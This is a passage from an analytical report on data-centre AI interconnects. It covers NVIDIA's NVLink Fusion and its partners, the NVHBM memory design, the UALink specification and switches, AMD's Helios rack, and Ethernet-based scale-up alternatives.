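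Critics object to how much of NVLink Fusion NVIDIA controls. In *NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion Stays Proprietary, Third Parties Can Only Work Around It* (TechPowerUp, June 2025), AleksandarK reported that NVIDIA controls the communication controller, the electrical circuits and the software that starts and manages each link, and that outside hardware needs a licence to use NVIDIA's switches. AleksandarK argued that partners' designs suffer because partners can't see inside these parts. ServeTheHome noted at launch that NVIDIA had not disclosed the chiplet's size or power use, both of which reduce the area and power left for the rest of the XPU. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* argues that NVIDIA is drawing custom accelerators into its own network to keep them from moving to open alternatives.

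The open UCIe interface weakens the lock-in somewhat. NVIDIA says it leaves customers free to choose other connections for current or later chips, and in principle a designer could keep the compute die and replace only the NVLink chiplet. But UCIe covers only the lower layers of the connection. Messages cross it in a format NVIDIA optimised for NVLink, so either the replacement chiplet would have to support that format or the compute die would have to support a second one. The customer would also need different switches and new communication software.

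A licensee's timetable also depends on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA releases a new Fusion version with each generation of its racks, and an XPU maker that wants the latest NVLink speed has to wait for the matching chiplet. If the XPU is late, it may ship with an older NVLink than NVIDIA's newest GPUs have.

A chipmaker might accept these terms to avoid developing the rest of the rack itself. Besides the accelerator, it needs a scale-up network, trays, cooling, power delivery and management software. NVIDIA estimates that developing these can cost billions of dollars and take years. The finished rack has hundreds of thousands of components from dozens of suppliers, and one late part can delay the project. Fusion customers can use MGX, NVIDIA's modular rack design, and buy from the suppliers that already make parts for NVIDIA's GPU racks.

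NVIDIA has an interest in making this sound difficult, but its customers say similar things. Sunghyun Park, chief executive of the chip startup Rebellions, estimates that copying NVIDIA's interconnect, switches and rack would take three to four years and enormous capital, according to a Korean news report (안, 박 and 권, 2026, *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*). ServeTheHome found it telling that even AWS, with its long experience of designing chips, preferred NVLink to developing its own protocol, switches and racks.

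Shared racks also let a data centre's owner start building before a custom chip is ready and change the mix of GPUs and XPUs later, since a data centre built for MGX can take either, according to NVIDIA's page on the programme. This matters to AWS, which already uses MGX racks for NVIDIA GPUs and plans to install two million more of those GPUs over the next two years. It also helps NVIDIA, because its GPUs are the easiest thing to put in the empty racks if a custom chip is late or disappoints.

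NVLink Fusion is probably a better deal for small customers than for large ones. A startup could hardly build a 72-chip network by itself, while a cloud company could, and the cloud company gives up more by letting a competitor supply part of every accelerator it makes.

### Who has signed up, and how far they have got

Most of the names on NVIDIA's partner list belong to companies that help others make chips. Fewer have committed a processor of their own.

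| Company | Role | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Designs its own XPU, Trainium4 | In development; racks expected in production in the second half of 2027 |
| d-Matrix | Designs an XPU, Raptor | Adoption announced in September 2026 |
| Rebellions, with SK Telecom | Designs an XPU, the R200; SK Telecom would run it | Memorandum of understanding, November 2026 |
| Fujitsu | Designs CPUs | Plans to pair its MONAKA-X with NVIDIA GPUs in Japan's FugakuNEXT supercomputer |
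| Intel, Arm, SiFive | Design CPUs or CPU cores | On NVIDIA's partner list |
| MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs | Design custom chips or connections for customers | Services on offer since May 2025 |
| Samsung, GUC | On NVIDIA's list beside the chip-design companies | On NVIDIA's partner list |
| Cadence, Synopsys | Supply design tools and ready-made circuit designs | Services on offer since May 2025 |
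| Qualcomm | Planned a CPU for use with NVIDIA GPUs | Missing from the September 2026 list |

The closest thing to an NVLink Fusion product on sale is the GB10, a small processor for desktop AI computers that joins a Grace CPU to a Blackwell GPU over C2C. MediaTek worked on it with NVIDIA, but NVIDIA sells it as one of its own chips, and it doesn't connect to the rack-scale network.

Trainium4 is the most important of the announced chips because of AWS's size. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the company's conference on 1 December 2026 that the chip was performing better than AWS had projected a year earlier. According to the new figures in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), it will have ten times Trainium3's computing power at 4-bit precision, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026)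 also reports a launch in 2027. Neither account mentions NVLink, but this doesn't suggest that AWS has changed its plans, since NVIDIA repeated in August 2026 that Trainium4 would support Fusion. That support doesn't establish how many Trainium4 racks will use it.

AWS is also becoming more of a rival to NVIDIA. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027. Until now, Amazon has only rented the chips out through its cloud. The paper also finds that Trainium3 gives better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300. If Amazon sells Trainium4 in the same way, NVIDIA will be supplying parts for chips that compete directly with its GPUs.

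D-Matrix, which makes chips for running trained models, intends to use much more NVIDIA technology than AWS does. Its racks will have NVIDIA's CPUs, network cards and Ethernet switches as well as NVLink, so the XPU will be almost the only major processor that d-Matrix designs itself. According to NVIDIA, d-Matrix's chief executive, Sid Sheth, says the reasons are speed and lower risk.

The Rebellions agreement is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA announced that the startup would connect its R200 to NVIDIA's platform and that SK Telecom, a Korean telecoms company, planned to deploy the resulting systems in its data centre. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) describes the signed agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a statement of intent. According to *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion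 MOU* (de Looper, 2026), the R200's specifications are still undisclosed. South Korea's science ministry supports the project as a way for Korean chips to reach foreign markets.

When NVLink Fusion launched, XPU.pub expected custom CPUs paired with NVIDIA GPUs to be more common than custom accelerators paired with NVIDIA CPUs, because a cloud company could build its own networking and security functions into the CPU. The most concrete announcements since then have been about accelerators, but neither kind of system is in wide use, so it's too early to say the prediction was wrong.

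### Why Qualcomm is missing

Qualcomm, best known for smartphone chips, was one of the two CPU makers at the launch. Reuters' *Qualcomm to make data center processors that connect to Nvidia chips* (2025) reported Qualcomm's plan to use NVIDIA's technology to link custom server CPUs to NVIDIA's AI chips. By September 2026, Qualcomm was no longer on the partner list that NVIDIA published with the d-Matrix announcement.

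Neither company seems to have explained this publicly. The most likely reason is that Qualcomm now plans to compete with NVIDIA's whole rack. In June 2026 Qualcomm (2026) presented its own range of data-centre products, with a CPU, an accelerator and networking. Fortune (2026) called the plan a challenge to NVIDIA's dominance in AI chips for data centres. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm's 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) interprets the networking plan as a move from cables between standard servers to an integrated rack network like those of NVIDIA and AMD, which would do the same job as NVLink.

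This doesn't prove that Qualcomm has left the programme. The first CPU in its new Dragonfly range won't enter production until the second half of 2028, according to Qualcomm's announcement of an agreement with Meta. The company could still add C2C to that chip or a later one. NVIDIA's list may also be incomplete.

### NVIDIA's investments in its partners

NVIDIA has invested in two of the companies that design custom chips for others. In March 2026 it invested $2 billion in Marvell, which announced the investment alongside a wider partnership (Marvell, 2026). Marvell is to supply custom XPUs and "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking". This could reduce NVIDIA's control over the hardware that connects the chips, but the announcement doesn't specify whether this networking includes switches, and it lists the NVLink interconnect among what NVIDIA will provide.

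In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) disclosed that it had bought $3.5 billion of convertible bonds from MediaTek, which competes with Marvell for custom-chip work. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership*, 2026). MediaTek will offer its customers a pre-tested accelerator base that includes the NVLink chiplet, C2C and NVIDIA's memory technology, so the customer mainly designs the compute part.

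Both companies had joined Fusion at its launch, so NVIDIA was not paying them to sign up. But a cloud company that seeks help with a custom chip may want to depend less on NVIDIA, and it now has fewer independent design houses to choose from. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) concludes that Broadcom is the only large design house left without a tie to NVIDIA.

### NVHBM: extending the programme to memory

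AI accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit next to the compute die. A base die at the bottom of each stack connects it to the compute die. In standard HBM, the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, is on the accelerator. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, which moves the controller into the base die. NVIDIA designs that base die and memory manufacturers build it.

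Because the accelerator no longer has to use a standard memory protocol, NVIDIA can replace the wide, slow connection between the accelerator and its memory with a narrower, faster one. The current HBM4 standard has more than two thousand signal pins, in 32 channels of 64 bits, according to Counterpoint Research. Fewer pins take up less of the compute die, including its edge, where the memory and NVLink connections both need space.

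NVIDIA promises up to 30% more memory bandwidth, 15% lower memory power and 67% less area for the memory interface than with HBM4E, the next version of the standard. Counterpoint Research finds that outsiders can check only the 67% figure, which follows from the number of pins. The other two figures depend on a baseline that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed, and TechRadar notes that HBM4E is still at the sampling stage. NVIDIA's figures for the space freed on the compute die also range from 25% to 30% within one technical post.

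NVIDIA calculates that the power saving would make room for up to 15,000 more XPUs in a one-gigawatt data centre, if each uses 2,000 watts. This is plausible. A gigawatt would run 500,000 such chips if nothing else used power, and to fit 515,000, each would have to save about 58 watts. If that is 15% of the memory's power, the memory must use about 390 watts, nearly a fifth of the chip's total, though NVIDIA doesn't state this assumption. NVIDIA also claims a 30% gain in overall performance per XPU, the same as the gain in memory bandwidth. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory might gain that much, but others would probably gain less.

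Marvell described the same architecture as NVHBM in December 2024, and in more detail, according to Counterpoint Research. NVIDIA's advantage is that it already has a rack to put the memory in and a customer, Amazon's chip-design unit Annapurna Labs. Counterpoint Research and StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* name Trainium4 as the first chip that will use NVHBM, while TechRadar reports that Annapurna hasn't specified a chip. NVIDIA's announcement supports TechRadar. It names Trainium4 as the first chip to support NVLink Fusion, but commits Annapurna only to working on NVHBM.

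## What does UALink offer instead, and how far has it got?

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) is an open specification for a scale-up network. It lets accelerators read and write one another's memory, as NVIDIA's GPUs do over NVLink, but NVIDIA doesn't control the specification. A group of NVIDIA's competitors and customers announced the project in May 2024 and incorporated the UALink Consortium that October. The consortium published version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 2.0 in April 2026. AMD uses the protocol in its new AI racks, but runs it over Ethernet switches rather than switches built for UALink.

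ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink* lists accelerator makers, Google, Microsoft and the network companies Broadcom and Cisco among UALink's early promoters. It treats the network companies as crucial because a rival to NVIDIA's systems needs switches as well as accelerators. By April 2025 Broadcom was no longer among the leaders. The board then consisted of the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Astera Labs, the cloud and internet companies AWS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and four others: Cisco, HPE, Synopsys and Apple.

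The official reason for UALink is to share the cost of building a reliable scale-up network. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025), written by an AMD fellow who co-chairs the consortium's technical task force, argues that this is a heavy burden for the whole industry. The Next Platform's blunter explanation is that everyone who buys AI hardware wants NVIDIA to have competition so that prices fall.

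### Who may build the parts

NVLink Fusion customers depend on NVIDIA for the chiplet, the switches and the software that manages them. With UALink, these can come from different companies. An accelerator designer can develop the link circuits from the specification or buy a finished design from Synopsys. According to Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects*, integrating a bought design typically takes 12 to 24 months.

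| | NVLink Fusion | UALink |
|---|---|---|
| Link circuits in the accelerator | NVIDIA's chiplet | Any designer |
| Switches | NVIDIA | Any switch maker |
| Network management software | NVIDIA | Any supplier, through standard interfaces |
| Fast connection to a CPU | NVLink-C2C | Outside the specification |
| Largest group of accelerators | 72 today | 1,024 on paper |

Kalyanasundharam describes UALink as a network for homogeneous devices, so buyers shouldn't expect to mix AMD's and Intel's accelerators in one group. UALink's openness mainly lets them choose, and later change, their switch supplier.

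### How a memory request travels

UALink supports reads, writes and atomic operations. To read another accelerator's memory, an accelerator creates a short request with the address to read. Its transaction layer packs this request into a 64-byte block, often together with requests and replies for other destinations. The data link layer gathers these blocks into a 640-byte block with a header and a checksum. The physical layer then adds error-correction data, which brings the block to 680 bytes, and sends it to a switch. The switch forwards the request to the right accelerator, and the data comes back the same way.

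If a checksum shows that a block is damaged, the sender at the other end of that link resends it. A sender also waits until the receiver has room, so busy switches don't need to drop data.

UALink's physical layer is almost the same as Ethernet's, so it can use Ethernet's cables, connectors and signal-boosting chips. Each lane runs at 212.5 Gb/s and delivers 200, the same ratio as 640 bytes to 680. Ethernet spreads neighbouring blocks over the wire to protect against bursts of noise, but the receiver then has to wait longer before it can repair a block. The consortium changed this so that UALink can spread them less, which reduces the delay but also the length of burst it can repair.

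Small headers keep the overhead low. In Kalyanasundharam's example, five writes of 256 bytes fill twenty 64-byte blocks. The five headers take 8 bytes each, the five acknowledgements take 4 bytes each, and a flow-control message takes another 4, which adds up to one more block. Data makes up 20/21 of the total, or 95.2%. But 256 bytes is the largest write UALink allows. With 64-byte writes, the 12 bytes of header and acknowledgement per write would reduce the share to about 84%.

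The consortium aims to complete a request and its reply in less than 1 µs, over cables shorter than four metres and across one to four racks. By comparison, Shen and colleagues measured 0.792 µs for a one-way write over NVLink on real hardware. The UALink figure is only a design goal, and it may not include the same steps inside the accelerators as the NVLink measurement.

Version 1.0 also lacks hardware cache coherence, so software has to keep cached copies up to date. Tom's Hardware expected a later version to add hardware coherence.

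### Matching NVLink's speed and group size

UALink groups lanes in fours, and each group carries 4 × 200 = 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, in each direction. Counted NVIDIA's way, with both directions added, that is 200 GB/s. So:

Blackwell: 1,800 ÷ 200 = 9 groups

Rubin: 3,600 ÷ 200 = 18 groups

Nine UALink groups have 36 lanes in each direction, as many as a Blackwell GPU has, because both designs run at 200 Gb/s per lane. UALink is at a disadvantage against Rubin because Rubin's NVLink 6 sends data both ways over the same wires, whereas UALink needs separate wires for each direction. An accelerator with 18 UALink groups would need 144 pairs of wires, twice as many as a Rubin GPU. A rack of 72 such accelerators would need 10,368 pairs, about the number of cables that NVIDIA avoided with its new signalling.

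UALink can connect up to 1,024 accelerators in what the consortium calls a pod, because each accelerator has a 10-bit address (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The first pods will probably be far smaller. In the layout that Kalyanasundharam describes, every switch has one port for each accelerator, so the largest pod would need switches with 1,024 ports. Even with a single 200 Gb/s lane per port, such a switch would have to carry about 205 terabits per second in each direction, seven times as much as the switch chip in NVIDIA's Blackwell rack.

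An operator can also divide a pod into virtual pods. Accelerators in a virtual pod can't communicate with those outside it, so a cloud company can rent parts of one pod to different customers. Optional encryption protects the customers' data on the shared switches.

### What version 2.0 added

The 2.0 release added computation inside the switch, which the consortium calls In-Network Compute. It serves the same purpose as NVIDIA's SHARP. The consortium had expected to finish this part in December 2025.

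The delay may not have mattered much to early customers. Ahmad Danesh of Astera Labs, which makes connectivity chips, told Tom's Hardware that many systems capable of in-network computing run with it switched off. Astera hopes to sell UALink products, so Danesh had reason to play down the gap. But as with SHARP, in-network computing saves less in an eight-accelerator server than in a 72-accelerator rack.

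The UALink Consortium's *Specifications* describes three other parts of the release. The first covers UALink chiplets that connect to a compute die over UCIe, as NVIDIA's NVLink chiplet does. If several companies make them, an accelerator designer could get a finished link without depending on one supplier. The second standardises how a whole pod is managed. The third is a separate document for the lower layers, which the consortium split out so that it can adopt faster lanes without rewriting the rest. The lanes still run at 200 Gb/s.

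### AMD Helios

AMD's MI400 series was the first family of accelerators designed to support UALink. AMD puts 72 of its top model, the MI455X, into Helios, a rack that competes directly with NVIDIA's Rubin NVL72. AMD rates Helios at 260 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth, or 3.6 TB/s per GPU, the same as Rubin.

AMD's Helios runs UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), in which Ethernet switches, rather than UALink switches, carry the memory requests between GPUs. Shilov (2026) reported in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that every Helios system on display in June 2026 worked this way, and that versions using native UALink would follow. HPE's Juniper networking business developed the Ethernet switch with Broadcom, which had left UALink's leadership.

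Before the launch, Tom's Hardware described UALoE as a fallback in case UALink switches were late. The site puts Ethernet's round trip at 2 µs or more, compared with UALink's target of less than 1 µs. AMD can probably avoid some of the software delays included in the Ethernet figure, because its GPUs still exchange memory requests, so the figure doesn't show how slow Helios is.

Buyers don't seem to mind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have committed to gigawatt-scale Helios deployments, and Microsoft and Oracle have also signed up, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026). AMD promises 30% more tokens per dollar than the Rubin NVL72. But Fierce Network points out that AMD's main networking figures come from simulations, so the network's real speed is harder to judge.

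The timetable for Helios is also unclear. AMD expected volume deployments in the second half of 2026, but The Next Web reports engineering samples in that period and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. On the later schedule, Helios would arrive more than six months after NVIDIA began delivering Rubin racks.

### The missing switches

UALink accelerators are of limited use without switches, which Tom's Hardware identified early on as the likely bottleneck. It named Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and Xconn as companies that might supply them in the second half of 2026. Marvell was also developing switches, but dropped the plan in early December 2026. Its chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins", and *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company will concentrate on UALink over Ethernet and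 other Ethernet-based scale-up products.

Weak demand for native UALink switches is a more likely reason for Marvell's move to Ethernet than NVIDIA's investment in the company, because Ethernet also competes with NVLink.

Astera Labs, still the most important candidate, told Tom's Hardware that it would deliver its first UALink products in 2026. It expects its Scorpio switches to become its largest source of revenue by the end of the year (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*). That forecast doesn't show demand for UALink, because the Scorpio family also includes PCIe switches.

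AWS could be an important UALink customer. When AWS launched Trainium3 in December 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that AWS would begin with PCIe-based switches and move to UALink switches later. AWS may have less reason to make that move now that it plans to support NVLink 6 in Trainium4.

Some other products support UALink, but they are weaker evidence of adoption than a switch would be. In October 2026, Marvell announced a retimer (a chip that restores a weakened signal) for both Ethernet and UALink, according to ServerNews' *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового поколения для ИИ-кластеров* (2026). Supporting both probably takes little extra work, because the two use nearly the same signals. *From MPI Semantics to Silicon* (Archer, 2026) lists both UALink and a competing Ethernet standard, ESUN, for a product due in 2027 from Cornelis Networks, which makes networks for supercomputers.

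### Ethernet as a rival open network

Broadcom, the leading maker of Ethernet switch chips, wants to replace the upper layers of UALink as well as its switches. In 2025 it published Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), a design for packing an accelerator's memory requests into Ethernet frames. That October the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), which works on common frame formats and switch behaviour. ESUN leaves the accelerator's side of the connection to other standards. Its first members included AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

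SUE competes with UALink most directly, because both define how accelerators exchange memory requests. ESUN mainly threatens native UALink switches, because an accelerator could in principle keep UALink's requests and send them over ESUN switches, much as Helios does with its own form of Ethernet.

Broadcom told Tom's Hardware that its Tomahawk Ultra switch was built for AI scale-up and was already available. That availability is its strongest argument. Ethernet also has many suppliers, and data-centre engineers know how to run it. Tom's Hardware objects that even with this switch, network cards have to translate an accelerator's reads and writes into remote-memory commands, which adds delay and complexity. UALink avoids the translation because the accelerator sends its requests directly.

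### NVIDIA's comparison with Ethernet

NVIDIA claims NVLink has three times lower latency and a ten times higher packet rate than off-the-shelf Ethernet. It doesn't say which equipment it tested, how large the packets were or how much bandwidth NVLink and Ethernet each had.

The packet rate depends on those details. The smallest standard Ethernet frame takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the gap before the next one, so an 800 Gb/s port can send about 1.2 billion frames per second. To send ten times as many packets at the same bandwidth, NVLink would need packets of about eight bytes, the size of a UALink request header with no data. NVIDIA may have counted many small requests packed together, or compared NVLink with Ethernet equipment that can't handle small frames at full speed. It may also have compared a whole GPU with a single port, since a Rubin GPU's NVLink connection has 18 times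 the bandwidth of an 800 Gb/s port.

The latency claim is easier to believe for ordinary Ethernet. If an NVLink reply takes as long as the 0.792 µs write that Shen and colleagues measured, a round trip takes about 1.6 µs. Three times that is about 4.8 µs, which is a plausible round trip for Ethernet with network cards and software on both sides.

Broadcom replies that a scale-up switch differs from an off-the-shelf one. It rates the Tomahawk Ultra at 250 nanoseconds per crossing and 77 billion packets per second. That is 1.2 billion packets per second for each of its 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, the most that standard frames allow. These are also a manufacturer's figures, and they leave out the time data spends in the accelerators and network cards. But they suggest that NVIDIA's ratios would shrink considerably against Ethernet built for scale-up.

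### Companies on both sides

AWS, Intel, Astera Labs and Synopsys sat on UALink's board in 2025 and are also NVIDIA Fusion partners. Arm, Cadence and Marvell have backed both as well. The suppliers among them give up little by doing so, since they can sell chips or designs to customers of either network. Chris Petersen of Astera Labs told Tom's Hardware that large cloud companies want open standards with several suppliers, a low total cost and fast delivery. UALink was designed to meet the first two demands, but NVLink Fusion has been ahead on delivery because NVIDIA's switches already exist.

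AWS has a different interest because it buys networks for its own chips. Supporting both UALink and NVLink Fusion gives it an alternative if NVIDIA raises its prices or delivers late. That alternative depends on someone building UALink switches.

AMD has the most to lose if UALink fails, because its GPUs compete with NVIDIA's and it can hardly rely on NVIDIA for the network. Kurtis Bowman, an AMD director who chairs the UALink Consortium, said in a statement on the consortium's site that AMD wants accelerator networks to be open and interoperable. UALoE lets AMD keep the protocol even if native switches never arrive, but AMD would then depend on Ethernet suppliers such as Broadcom, which promotes a competing protocol.
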